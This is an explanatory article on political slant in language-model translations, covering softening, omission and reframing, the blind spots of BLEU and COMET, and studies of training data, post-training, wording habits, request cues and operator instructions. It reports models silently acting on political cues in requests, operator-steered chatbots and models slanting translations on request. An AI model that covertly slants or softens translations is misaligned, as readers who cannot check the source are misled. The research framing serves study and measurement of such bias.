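# Political slant in translations made by language models

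## What political slant in a translation is

Political slant in a translation is a pattern of changes that, over many texts, favours one political side more than the other. A single mistranslated word is not slant, even if the error is serious. Slant now matters in practice because people translate a great deal of text with language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and most of these users cannot read the original. Someone in Ohio who can't read Spanish and wants to know what an opposition leader said in Caracas gets a fluent English paragraph but can't check it against the original.

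### How a language model translates

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes, for every word that could come next, how probable that word is. (Strictly, it works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) To get a translation, a user types an instruction such as "Translate this speech into English" and pastes in the source text, meaning the original. The model computes which English word most probably comes first, writes it, adds it to the text so far, computes the next one, and goes on like this until the most probable continuation is to stop. If i is the instruction, x the source text and y₁, y₂, y₃ the words of the translation, the model builds a translation for which this product is large:

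P(y₁ | i, x) × P(y₂ | i, x, y₁) × P(y₃ | i, x, y₁, y₂) × …

Each factor is the probability of one word given everything before it. Most assistants pick each word at random from the more likely ones, so two translations of the same speech can differ slightly.

This procedure never compares the finished translation with the speech or with the facts. *AI Transcription and Translation in Journalism*, from CNTI, a research centre on news and technology, warns journalists that the tools cannot determine what is true. The French researcher François Yvon similarly told the BBC that what is probably correct is not the same as what is correct, as Colliander (2026) reported for Swedish readers in *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden*.

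Older translation systems also used probabilities. Yao (2026) recounts in *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate* that Google Translate started in 2006 with statistics on words and short phrases, moved to neural networks in 2016 and now uses Google's Gemini models. A neural system of 2016 also wrote one probable word after another, but unlike a language model, it had learned mainly from sentences paired with their human translations, could only translate and could not take instructions. According to the GDELT Project's *When Machine Translation Begins To Encode "Values"*, engineers designed such systems as neutral converters, and the systems would attempt any news article in the world, even if the result was close to gibberish.

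A language model has broader training than older translation systems. It has learned from a vast amount of general text, including polemics and party programmes, and its developers have then trained it further on examples and ratings of good behaviour. Asscher and Musolesi (2026), in *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI*, stress that the same system translates a speech, gives medical advice and writes code, and that it has general traits, including some form of ethics, that aren't specific to any of these jobs. One advantage is that a user can tell the model to keep the insults or to explain party names to foreigners, which wasn't possible with Google Translate in 2016.

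A language model can also fail in new ways, since it can depart from its instructions as well as from the source text. *Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (2025) treats these as separate kinds of failure and collects 5,435 human-checked cases in translations from English into eleven languages. In tests of 17 models, the patterns of failure varied with model size and source text length, among other factors.

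The best-known figure for the scale of use is Google's estimate of around one trillion words a month across Translate, Search and its visual tools, Lens and Circle to Search. Yao, a Google vice president, gave that figure in April 2026, along with more than a billion monthly users and almost 250 languages. The figure is very round, and *New AI-powered live translation and language learning tools in Google Translate* (Sheets, 2025) had given the same one eight months earlier. Colliander points out that it does not include DeepL, Microsoft or the AI assistants.

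Google does not say how much of the trillion words it translates each month is political. Probably not much is, since the phrase people translate most often is "Thank you", but even one word in a thousand would be a billion words a month.

*An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 99.97% of machine translation users are not professional translators. It also cites a survey of 2,520 public service workers in the United Kingdom, a third of whom had used machine translation in their work. Most of these users worked in health and social care, and some worked in legal services and the police. Some readers use machine translation without knowing it, because a website or an app can translate a text without notifying them.

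### Shift, softening, omission and reframing

The definitions below use an invented sentence from an opposition politician in a Spanish-speaking country: *"El domingo la policía del régimen asesinó a once manifestantes, y el ministro que dio la orden debe ir a la cárcel."* A reader who doesn't know Spanish might get any of these four English translations.

| Translation | English text |
|---|---|
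| Faithful | On Sunday the regime's police murdered eleven demonstrators, and the minister who gave the order must go to prison. |
| With softening | On Sunday the regime's police killed eleven demonstrators, and the minister who gave the order should answer for it. |
| With an omission | On Sunday the regime's police murdered eleven demonstrators, and the minister must go to prison. |
| With reframing | On Sunday eleven demonstrators died during a government police operation, and the minister who gave the order must go to prison. |

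A *shift* is any difference in meaning, tone or emphasis between the source text and the translation, so every row after the first contains at least one. *Softening* makes an accusation, insult, threat or demand weaker. Changing "murdered" to "killed" removes the accusation that the police committed a crime and leaves open that they had a reason. The demand that a minister "should answer for it" could be met by just a difficult session in parliament.

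An *omission* is content in the source text that is missing from the translation. The four words omitted in the table's example accuse the minister personally. The remaining text is grammatical and reads as complete, which is why omissions are hard to notice from the translation alone.

*Reframing* keeps the facts but changes who is to blame, what an act is called or whose viewpoint the sentence takes. The last row still includes the day, the number of dead and the police, but the demonstrators die during an operation and no one is described as killing them. It also replaces "regime" with "government". "Regime" is a *loaded term*, a word that signals which side the speaker is on, because it denies that these people have any right to govern.

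Some shifts fit more than one category. Translating a word for "murdered" as "killed" weakens the accusation and also changes the name of the act, so one researcher might count it as softening and another as reframing. Published rates for either category therefore depend partly on the coding rules. Translating the same word as "butchered" would strengthen the accusation, which is no more faithful than weakening it. Many shifts, such as a change of rhythm, have no political content.

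### Error, unavoidable choice and slant

Machine translation often makes mistakes, and most of them have no political slant. Carol Bereuter, a medical translator whom Colliander quotes from the BBC article, has seen a text in which the Greek letter μ, for "micro", was translated as "milli", which makes a dose a thousand times too high. Colliander also reports a study by John Zimmerman, the founder of a Swiss non-profit that translates Wikipedia articles with AI. In the 119 Wikipedia articles he studied, editors changed 27% of the machine's text before publication. Three-quarters of the corrections fixed mistakes the AI had introduced, and between 5 and 6% of the errors altered the meaning of the original.

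Errors like these also occur in political texts. If a system translates the Spanish *once* (eleven) as "seven", the minister benefits. This is still just an error, because the same system may turn eleven into seventy in another article, which would benefit the opposition.

Slant can be detected only by counting shifts across many translations. Suppose a researcher finds 200 politically relevant shifts in a large set of translations and marks each as helping the government or the opposition. If the shifts are independent and equally likely to help either side, about 100 should fall on each side, with a standard deviation of about 7 (√(200 × ½ × ½)). A count of 108 to 92 would be unremarkable. A count of 130 to 70 is more than four standard deviations from even, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance less than once in ten thousand tries.

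The count means little, though, unless the texts come from both sides in comparable numbers. Even then, a system might soften every insult, whoever utters it. If the opposition insults more, the system will soften more of the opposition's language, which is slant by the definition used here, although the system treats identical sentences identically. The total matters for the effect on readers, but finding out whether the model handles the two parties differently requires comparing texts that are equally rude.

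Some shifts occur because the target language has no neutral word, and these are neither mistakes nor signs of a lean. Disputed place names are the clearest case. When an Argentine senator says *las Malvinas*, the ordinary Spanish name for the islands, it tells a Spanish speaker little about the senator's politics. In English, "the Malvinas" sounds like support for Argentina's claim. "The Falklands" is the ordinary English name, but it has the senator using Britain's name for the islands, perhaps in a sentence that denies Britain's right to them. The United Nations writes both names, with "Falkland Islands" first in English and "Malvinas" first in Spanish. Even that is a position of sorts, because it presents the matter as open, and both governments consider it settled.

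Hebrew has both the biblical name "Judea and Samaria" and a literal equivalent of "the West Bank", so an Israeli politician who uses the biblical name has chosen it over an available alternative. A translator can keep that choice in English, but some readers won't know which territory it refers to. Translating it as "the West Bank" makes the territory clear but drops the speaker's position on who the land belongs to. A system can also introduce the other side's name for a disputed territory, as when machine-made subtitles at the Japanese broadcaster NHK gave the Senkaku Islands their Chinese name.

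A workable test is whether a closer word was available. English has "murdered" for *asesinó*, so the translator didn't have to use "killed". For *las Malvinas*, every option has drawbacks, and a critic who objects to one should be ready to name a better one. Such forced choices can still contribute to slant if a system makes them in dozens of disputes and favors the same bloc of countries each time, but one name in one text is poor evidence of that pattern.

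### What a translator owes, and to whom

Whether a shift is also a fault depends on the standard the translator follows. The translation scholar Andrew Chesterman distinguished several standards in 2001, which are described in *Revisiting the notions of translation ethics in Saudi Arabia*, a survey of working translators. Under an ethics of representation, translators who add, alter or omit information are responsible for the inaccuracy. Under an ethics of service, they follow the client's instructions. Under an ethics of communication, they aim for understanding between cultures, and under a norm-based ethics, they follow what people expect of a translation, which varies with place and period. Carpuat and colleagues also describe more radical positions. In one, the source text may serve merely as inspiration if the client wants that, and in another, the right choice may be to refuse to translate.

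In the invented sentence, a translator aiming for faithful representation keeps "murdered", because the politician used that word. A translator working for a news agency would write "killed" if the agency had a rule against "murdered" before a court has convicted anyone, as it might. Professionals learn of such wishes from a translation brief, a note from the client on the purpose of the translation, where it will appear and who will read it. Most users of machine translation never write one, and Carpuat and colleagues suspect that many do not realise it matters.

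Adapting a translation to its reader might mean adding a few words to explain which minister the text mentions. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) proposes a method for telling a model the audience and intent of a translation, and acknowledges that people could use such control to adjust a text for persuasion or impersonation.

Avoiding harm is the most contentious of these standards in politics. Suppose the politician goes on to tell the crowd to burn the minister's house down. Asscher and Musolesi discuss a similar case, in which the source text is inciting and misogynistic and fidelity to it conflicts with general morality. They quote Chesterman's view that a professional ethic must give way to more general ethics, since a profession is only a small part of society. They contrast this with the view of Anthony Pym, another translation scholar, who wants an ethics based on the activity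 of translating and declines to judge which causes are right.

Preventing harm is a weaker reason to soften a translation than it first appears. A translator who tones down the call to arson may keep it from spreading, but also makes a dangerous speaker look moderate to the foreign readers, officials and judges who have to decide how dangerous the speaker is. If the text is too harmful to pass on, an open refusal at least lets the reader know that something is missing.

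None of these standards is correct by definition. Asscher and Musolesi insist that whoever evaluates a translation chooses the benchmark, and they mention postcolonial scholars who would give up literal accuracy to rework a source text so that it undermines social inequality. Still, for someone who reads a translation to find out what a politician said, the natural standard is faithfulness, meaning how far the translation keeps the source text's content, force and viewpoint. A client or publisher may have good reasons to depart from it, but the reader needs to know if they did.

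*ETHICA-MT* (Asscher, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tests which of these standards language models follow by default, and whether they can follow a different one on request. Its benchmark covers six languages and draws competing standards from translation studies. It consists of situations in which a translator can satisfy one standard only by sacrificing another. The models mostly defaulted to faithful representation, and were uneven at following a specified standard at the expense of the others. The outputs were hard to evaluate, both for human judges and for automatic methods.

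The first finding should reassure readers somewhat, since it means that the typical model does not generally improve the speeches it translates, but it does not rule out slant. A model that translates nineteen speeches in twenty faithfully and softens the twentieth still "predominantly" represents its sources, but its translations are slanted if the speech it softens tends to come from the same political side. The second finding matters to anyone who tries to control a model with instructions, because an instruction that works in one model may do little in another.

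Asscher and Musolesi suggest studying the exceptions by giving a model a series of slightly different situations and finding the point at which it switches from one standard to another. Their example is an AI legal adviser that keeps a client's secret when the threat to other people is vague but reveals it when the threat is imminent. For political translation, the series could be versions of one speech with increasingly severe insults, and the switch would be the point where the model starts softening them.

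### Why quality scores miss it

Developers mostly judge translation systems by automatic scores, and two of the commonest are BLEU and COMET. BLEU compares the machine's output with a reference translation, one that a human has made of the same text. It takes the share of single words in the output that also occur in the reference, then the shares of two-word, three-word and four-word runs, and combines the four in a geometric mean, with a deduction if the output is too short. The result goes from 0 to 100. Here is how it works on the invented sentence:

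> **Reference:** On Sunday the regime's police murdered eleven demonstrators, and the minister who gave the order must go to prison.
>
> **Machine:** On Sunday the regime's police murdered eleven demonstrators, and the minister who gave the order must not go to prison.

Counting punctuation marks as words, the machine's version matches on 21 of 22 single words, 19 of 21 pairs, 17 of 20 triples and 15 of 19 runs of four. That gives an extremely high BLEU score of 87.3 to a translation in which the politician wants the minister to stay out of prison. Replacing "demonstrators" with "protesters" in the reference, which changes nothing that matters, gives a score of 86.6. Replacing "murdered" with "killed" instead, which does matter, gives the same score. A free but faithful version, "Regime police murdered eleven protesters on Sunday; jail the minister who ordered it.", has no run of four words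 in common with the reference, so the plain formula gives it zero. BLEU's designers meant it for whole collections of text, where accidents of wording partly cancel out.

COMET is a neural network trained on human ratings of translations. In its standard form, it takes the source text, the translation and a reference translation, and predicts the rating a person would give. It handles paraphrase far better than BLEU, and it may well give a lower score for the stray "not". But it too produces a single number for overall quality, and the reference may itself be slanted, since human translators have political views. Neither score shows which side a shift helped. A system that softened twenty opposition speeches and no government ones could get the same average as one that softened ten of each.

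## How slant gets into a model's translation

Anything that changes a language model's word probabilities can slant its translations. Most research on the causes has tested how models answer political questions rather than how they translate. But a model that praises a government when asked about it might still translate that government's critics accurately.

| Cause | When it acts | Where the evidence of a political effect comes from |
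|---|---|---|
| Training text | In the first training, on a vast amount of general text | Answers to questions |
| Later training | Before release, when developers train for preferred behaviour | Answers, many of them multiple-choice |
| Habits of wording | While the model translates | Translations, but only a few examples |
| The user's request | With each translation | Translations, but only the choice of language |
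| The operator's choice | Whenever the operator changes its instructions | Answers, and one small test with translations |

### Training text

Some governments write part of their country's news, and language models learn from it. For *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues took about 530,000 articles that Chinese newspapers had published from government scripts and about 199,000 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches "Xi Jinping Thought". They then searched CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models, for documents that shared long runs of words with these articles. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents (1.64%) matched, roughly 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents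 came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would not remove most of this material.

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the team gave the companies' models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of Chinese state media and checked whether the models could finish them. The models finished between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the ordinary Chinese web. The text was very probably in the models' training data, but that alone doesn't mean it changed their output.

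To test for such a change, the team used Llama 2 13B, a model from Meta that anyone can download and that had been trained on relatively little Chinese. They trained copies of it further on one of three kinds of Chinese text: news scripted by the government, unscripted state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, and random web pages. Each copy then got the usual English-language training in good behaviour, and the team asked it 144 questions about China. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. The other two kinds of text had a weaker effect in the same direction. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model said it is, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model denied it and called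 China a democracy.

This is good evidence that scripted news can change a model, but the experiment differs from commercial training. Llama's training data had little other Chinese text to offset the articles, and the articles came at the end of its main training. In commercial training, they are scattered among far more text. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how well their experiment imitates those conditions.

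With commercial models, the researchers could only compare answers. Nine research assistants read pairs of answers that GPT-3.5 had given to the same question in Chinese and in English, without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3% of the time, and about half the time when the question had nothing to do with China. With a language model as the judge, the figure was 84% for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus. Across 37 countries with a language spoken mostly within their own borders, the less free a country's press was, the more the models' answers in its language favoured its government, compared with their answers in English.

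Chinese and English differ in much besides censorship, so in 2025 researchers at the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that studies internet censorship, compared two scripts of one language. Mainland China uses Simplified characters, while Taiwan and Hong Kong, where censorship is lighter, mostly use Traditional ones. In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt asked seven American models to "tell me about" more than 1,600 subjects in both scripts, ten times each. When asked about the Uyghurs in Simplified characters, ChatGPT mentioned some tension with Han people in recent years, but when asked in Traditional characters, it wrote about genocide and concentration camps. The team also searched Common Crawl, a web archive used to build many training sets, for 326 sites that follow Chinese censorship rules and found 325.

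The overall results were less clear than the Uyghur example. Ahmed and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise censored Chinese text, and it correctly classified 91% of a set of news articles. For four of the seven models, the classifier rated answers in Simplified characters as censored significantly more often than answers in Traditional characters. One of those four, Llama 3.2, also showed a significant difference on harmless nouns, where censorship is unlikely to be the reason. The two Claude models showed the opposite pattern, with almost none of their Simplified answers flagged but a substantial portion of their Traditional ones. So the models do answer differently in the two scripts, but censored training text is only part of the explanation, and its role may vary between models.

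### Later training

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, argue that a model's preferences between countries come from the later training on examples and ratings, not from the initial training on general text. They tested seven models, three Western and four Chinese, whose developers had released versions from both before and after this later training. The models read short invented incidents involving two real countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and had to choose which country had acted more justifiably. The researchers also swapped the countries' roles and asked which had acted *less* justifiably, to rule out a preference for whichever country came first.

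The scores are log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of one answer divided by that of the other, so zero is neutral. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15 for China before the later training, or odds of about 0.86 to 1, which is too close to even to count as a preference. Afterwards it scored +2.91, or about 18 to 1 in China's favour.

In six of the seven models, the later training shifted preferences towards the developer's side. All three Western models moved against China, and three of the four Chinese models moved in its favour. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because seven coin tosses split at least six to one 12.5% of the time. Of the Chinese models, only Qwen ended up clearly pro-China. Bladon and Bent also concede that the earlier versions may have had preferences that a multiple-choice question does not reveal. All the models were small, and the incidents did not cover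 Taiwan, Xinjiang or the other topics on which a Chinese developer is most likely to have a view.

Instructing Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible only partly reduced its preference, by 56% on one question and 36% on the opposite one. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that simple instructions did little to change which country's version of a historical event a model favoured. Even among invented countries, Qwen favoured "Zhaodong", which sounds Chinese, and favoured "Bretherland" least.

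Other evidence suggests that the slant comes from the training text. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled documents from the training sets of three open models. Left-leaning documents were 1.7 to 6.3 times as common as right-leaning ones. On eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, the positions in the documents correlated strongly with those in the models' answers (r = 0.88). In most of the models, the correlation was already strong before any post-training.

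Both findings may be right. People argue about migration and welfare all over the web, and a model can pick up the majority view from those arguments. No article discusses an invented incident between, say, Canada and Indonesia, so a preference about it has to come from something more general, which later training might well supply. Neither study involved translation. Later training could also affect translations in a simpler way, unrelated to countries, because developers reward polite, inoffensive answers. A model trained this way might tone down an insult that it should translate faithfully.

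### Habits of wording

In any translation, the commonest wording in the target language has an advantage. Suppose a and b are two possible wordings for the same source text x. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of their probabilities is

P(a | x) / P(b | x) = [P(x | a) / P(x | b)] × [P(a) / P(b)]

The first factor on the right compares how well the two wordings fit the source text, and the second compares how common they are in that kind of sentence. A model doesn't compute the two factors separately, but the equation holds for any consistent set of probabilities.

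Russian officials usually speak of the *prisoyedineniye* of Crimea, its "joining" to Russia. "Accession" is a fairly close English equivalent, but English texts about Crimea mostly use "annexation". Suppose, for illustration, that "accession" fits the Russian word eight times better but "annexation" is forty times more common. Multiplying fit by frequency makes "annexation" five times as probable, and the English reader sees a Russian official appear to admit that Russia seized Crimea. This kind of slant is less likely in translation from English into Russian, because the Russian word *anneksiya* fits "annexation" so closely that a euphemism would have to be vastly more common to displace it.

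The common wording differs between languages partly because media coverage does. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a dataset of 118 million articles from state media, includes a language model's comparison of coverage of Crimea. State media in Ukrainian present the 2014 referendum as a violation of international law, while those in Russian report 96.77% support and Crimea's historical ties to Russia. A model trained on both learns different stock phrases in each language.

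Sharkey (2025), in *Translation and Ideology in the Age of AI*, uses "mass ideology" to mean the biases in translators' collective output, which translation systems absorb from the human translations in their training data. Sharkey contrasts it with "elite ideology", the limits that developers, under pressure from governments and investors, place on a chatbot afterwards. To observe mass ideology, Sharkey used DeepL, a translation service whose output is stable enough to show the effect of changing a single word. In a German short story, a young man recalls his mother cooking for him at half past two in the morning, which he found *ganz selbstverständlich*. DeepL translated this as "I took it for granted", but when Sharkey changed the mother to a father, the translation became "I thought it was completely natural". In another story, when Sharkey renamed a girl called Monika "Max", every "father"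 and "mother" became "dad" and "mum", while the name "Theodore" brought back "father" and "mother".

These examples come from actual translations and show that a word in one place can change the wording elsewhere. Sharkey's political examples are much less convincing. A German website for schoolchildren explains that the left puts the freedom of the general public above individual freedom, and that the right puts individual freedom above social equality. DeepL wrote "takes precedence over" for the left and "is prioritised over" for the right. Sharkey thinks this makes the left's values look natural and the right's look imposed. Few readers would feel that difference, and the two German sentences also differ in grammar, since *über* takes the dative in one and the accusative in the other. The only other political example is a pair of sentences about American parties, where DeepL wrote that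 Democrats are "in favour of" change and Republicans "advocate" stability, and two pairs of sentences are not enough to conclude that DeepL leans left.

English usage may affect a translation even between two other languages. Some systems explicitly translate into English first and then into the target language, and *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment* (2026) describes this as common practice. *MultiSlav* (2025), on translation between Slavic languages, warns that going through English can lose information that those languages express in their word endings.

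Language models may also pass through English internally when they process other languages. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, examined the intermediate steps of models that were processing French, German, Dutch and Mandarin sentences. For words that carry much of the meaning, these steps were closest to English at first, and only later to the output language. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, saw the same pattern when Llama 2 7B translated the word "book" from German or Russian into Chinese. Other models work differently. According to *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025), models adapted to Japanese tend to pass through Japanese instead. Researchers have also found concepts in Claude 3.5 Haiku that belong to no particular language.

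Translating through English could have political consequences. Russian distinguishes *russkiye*, ethnic Russians, from *rossiyane*, citizens of Russia. Kazakh makes the same distinction, but everyday English uses "Russians" for both. If a Russian politician promises to protect *russkiye* abroad, many Kazakhs will want to know whether that includes their ethnic Russian neighbours, and a system that translates through English may get it wrong. The risk is probably smaller when the intermediate step happens inside a language model, because a step that resembles an English word can still hold distinctions the word lacks. Zhang and colleagues tested single everyday words, so we can't tell from their results how much of a political distinction survives.

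### The request

A user's wording also gives the model information. In *We're Cooked!*, Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov (2026) tested how much models infer from a single charged word. They asked for a recipe in the language of "the aggressor", "the enemy", "the coloniser" or, as a neutral comparison, "the neighbour", without naming the language.

The recipe was always in English, but the request was in English or one of 16 other languages. Some requests were for a national dish, such as borscht for Ukraine or khachapuri for Georgia, and others were for pancakes, which have no national association. The eight models were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, Mistral Large and four Chinese models: GLM-5, Qwen 3.7 Plus, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek v4 Flash. Each model received all 196 combinations of language, dish and charged word ten times, for a total of 15,680 responses. GPT-4o sorted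 the responses by whether the model had translated the recipe, changed only its style, repeated it, asked which language the user meant, refused or returned nothing.

Refusals were rare, and most models readily picked a language. Some pairings of request language and output language appeared in all eight models: Russian for requests in Ukrainian, Georgian, Armenian and Azerbaijani; Arabic for Hebrew; Spanish for Portuguese; and Lao for Thai. Apart from English, Russian was the most frequent choice for almost every combination of model and charged word. No model defaulted to its developer's own language. Claude produced only 11 different pairings and GPT-5 produced 25, while Gemini and the Chinese models each produced between 35 and 42. Claude and GPT-5 were also the most likely to ask what the user meant. Mistral translated less often than most, and almost never when the word was "coloniser".

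The models also differed in whether they gave a reason. Kimi, Mistral, DeepSeek and GLM-5 gave one most often, mainly citing a war, an occupation or colonial rule. GPT-5 and Claude gave vague reasons, and Qwen gave the least explanation. In these results, only Qwen fits the claim in the paper's abstract that Chinese models resolve conflicts silently.

If a Georgian asks for a pancake recipe in "the aggressor's language" and a model replies in Russian, the model has judged that Russia is the aggressor. Unless it gives a reason, the user isn't told that it made a judgement. Many Georgians would agree with that judgement and would find it rather obtuse of the model to ask which language they meant. The Armenian case is more troubling because an Armenian who writes "the aggressor" may well mean Azerbaijan, yet every model chose Russian for at least some of the Armenian requests.

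It's unclear how much of this is political. Russian led under nearly every word, and the words included the neutral "neighbour". It also led by more for pancakes than for national dishes, which could mean that the models default to Russian when a request gives them few other cues. The sample is smaller than it looks because Gorovaia and colleagues used a setting at which a model picks the most probable word each time, so ten repeats of a request add little to the first. They describe the work as exploratory and ran no significance tests.

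The experiment shows that a model can act on a political cue in a request without telling the user, but it does not measure faithfulness. The researchers did not compare the translated recipes with the English original, so a Russian recipe that left out an ingredient would count the same as a perfect one. Recipes also contain no accusations or threats that a model could soften. To find out whether a cue such as "translate this regime propaganda" also changes the wording of a speech, researchers would have to keep the target language fixed and vary only the cue.

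### The operator's choice

The company that runs a translation service can give the model instructions that users never see. It might tell the model which name to use for a disputed territory, or to use a milder tone. Some of this is ordinary editing. News agencies do the same under published style rules, but users of a translation app usually have no such rules to consult.

Operators sometimes change a model's political behaviour. Waight and colleagues note that xAI acknowledged a change to its chatbot Grok that had steered it towards a particular political topic. That case involved the chatbot's answers, but Sharkey asked chatbots to translate a short story in line with a named ideology, such as feminism or fascism. GPT-4 refused 14 of 33 such requests in 2023, while its successor GPT-4o refused 2 of 41 in 2025. A model that slants a translation when a user asks will presumably do the same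 for an operator.

Governments can also set the limits that operators place on their models. Sharkey cites a 2024 Chinese technical document that requires models to uphold "core socialist values", and DeepSeek, a Chinese model, refused the request for a pro-NATO translation. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a slant is deliberate or a side effect. Bladon and Bent could not determine whether Alibaba had wanted a pro-China model or had produced one while training for something else. Waight and colleagues believe that state media's influence on models has so far been unintentional.

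### Do answers predict translations?

Much of the evidence on training text and later training would carry over to translation if a model that favours one side in its answers also favoured it when translating. There is some reason to expect this, because both tasks use the same learned probabilities. But when a model answers a question, it has no source text, so the first factor in the equation above drops out and the answer depends almost entirely on what the model has learned. In a translation, the source text settles most of the content. The Spanish *asesinó* fits "murdered" far better than "killed", so a model would need a strong preference for "killed" to choose it. A model's answers should therefore be a poor guide to how it translates plain statements, but a better guide to how it translates text that is vague or has no close equivalent. The finding by Asscher, Ahmad and colleagues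 that models mostly default to faithful representation fits this expectation.

The studies also mostly left out the case that matters to an English speaker reading translated Chinese news, in which the model takes in Chinese text and writes English. Waight and colleagues compared Chinese questions answered in Chinese with English questions answered in English. Ahmed and colleagues also tried English questions with Chinese answers, which reduced the bias in most models without removing it. The closest test is a side experiment by Bladon and Bent, who gave models the incident in Chinese and the question in English. Mistral's score for China rose from −3.02 to −0.03, almost the same as when both were in Chinese. This suggests that the language of the text can matter more than the language of the instruction. But Qwen, which favoured China either way, moved only from +3.09 to +2.52, and Mistral's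 English figure is unreliable because the model seldom gave one of the permitted answers.

The studies of answers also depend on translation. Bladon and Bent had Claude translate their incidents into Chinese and French, and they warn that Claude's wording may have affected the comparison between languages. The research assistants in the *Nature* study read both answers in the same language, so one of each pair had been translated. They could still tell which was more favourable to the government, so translation had not erased the difference.

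Researchers don't always separate evidence about models' answers from evidence about their translations. Gorovaia and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Oleg Smirnov as showing that translations of a civil-society document legitimise or delegitimise it depending on the language, but judging by its title, that paper is about how models analyse contested documents. *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs* (2025) describes itself as the first work, to its authors' knowledge, to use machine translation to probe the political biases of multilingual models. Running both kinds of test on the same models would directly check whether answers predict translations. If they do, Qwen should soften criticism of China more than Llama does, and the Qwen model that Alibaba trained further should soften it more than the version before that training.

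## How often stance and loaded wording change

Researchers who have examined actual translations counted different things, so the following two results can both be true even though they seem to disagree about how much of the political content changes. In one test, every model distorted opinions in at least one language pair. In another, about 95% of posts had no detectable problem after translation.

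Suppose a model changes one loaded term in five, and one paragraph in ten contains such a term. A researcher who tests only loaded terms will report a 20% rate of change, while one who counts all paragraphs will report 2%. A researcher who checks only whether each article is still for or against its subject may find no change, because an article can lose its harshest word and still be hostile.

### Stance

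Stance is the position a text takes for or against something. In *Biases in Translation*, Shafiabadi and Yvon (2026) hold that translation should leave stance unchanged, so an article that opposes a carbon tax in the original should still oppose it in English. They compare source texts and translations with two standard statistical tests. McNemar's test compares the number of texts whose stance moved one way with the number that moved the other way, and the two-proportion Z-test compares the share of favourable texts, for example, before and after translation. To check the tests, they deliberately distorted some translations by varying amounts and confirmed that the tests were sensitive to the degree of distortion.

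They then applied the method to twelve multilingual models. None reliably preserved stance for every pair of source and target languages.

At the usual 5% threshold for significance, a model that never shifted stance would still fail in at least one of 20 directions 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). But if the models' results were independent, all twelve would fail by chance only about once in 200 tries. So the finding is probably real, although each model may still do well in most directions.

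A failed test also doesn't show how many texts changed stance. Suppose a model translates 10,000 articles, changing 60 from "against" to "for" and 30 from "for" to "against". That split is more than three standard deviations from even, so the model fails, yet 99.1% of the articles kept their stance. If the model instead changed 1,000 articles in each direction, it would pass, even though a fifth of the articles would have the wrong stance. Tests like this are good at finding slant, which is what Shafiabadi and Yvon built them for. Someone who depends on one translation of one speech also needs to know how often stance changes in either direction.

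Any such test also requires judging each article's stance in both languages. If the judge, whether a person or a program, misses sarcasm in Finnish but not in English, some articles will seem to change their position even though the translation preserved it.

### Loaded terms between Hebrew and English

A model's political slant can reverse with the direction of translation. Levit, Zhitomirsky-Geffet and Pshititsky (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Ideological Moderation and Bias in LLM Translation*, had ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 translate politically sensitive texts between Hebrew and English. They compared the translations with the source texts, looking at terms such as "terrorist", "militant" and "Judea and Samaria". ChatGPT-4's translations into English leaned left, and its translations into Hebrew leaned right. Claude and Gemini kept closer to the source.

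The divide between left and right in Israel has a lot to do with the conflict with the Palestinians, so changing "Judea and Samaria" to "the West Bank", or "terrorist" to "militant", would be a shift to the left, and the opposite changes would be shifts to the right.

ChatGPT-4's translations leaned left in English and right in Hebrew, more likely because the model drifts towards the most common wording in each language than because it has a political opinion. An opinion should have made it lean the same way in both directions. The same drift can turn Crimea's "accession" into "annexation". English-language news mostly uses "the West Bank" and often "militants", while Israeli news in Hebrew often uses the biblical name for the territory, and its ordinary word for an attacker is *mechabel*, which means "terrorist". Training in politeness can't explain the whole pattern, because a model that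 only avoided harsh words would choose milder ones in Hebrew too.

Levit and colleagues also discuss Hebrew as a low-resource language, one with relatively little text for a model to learn from. This could make the problem worse if that text contains few examples of the less common usage.

If this explanation is right, each audience reads the other side's statements in its own vocabulary. An Israeli member of parliament's *mechablim* becomes "militants" for British readers, and a British newspaper's "militants" becomes *mechablim* for Israeli readers. Both audiences would underestimate how much they disagree about what to call these people, and neither would notice anything odd in the text. A researcher who averaged the two directions might also find no slant, because the opposite slants would partly cancel out.

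Claude and Gemini had better results, which suggests that ChatGPT-4's wording was avoidable. English has the word "terrorist" and the name "Judea and Samaria", so a closer translation was available.

These results don't show how often wording changes in ordinary political text. Researchers choose terms like these because they are disputed, and a speech about pensions may contain none of them. The models are also old. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and Gemini 2.0 in December 2024. Newer models may well do better, but English and Hebrew newspapers still use different words, so the pull towards each language's usual wording remains.

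### Labels that drift between cultures

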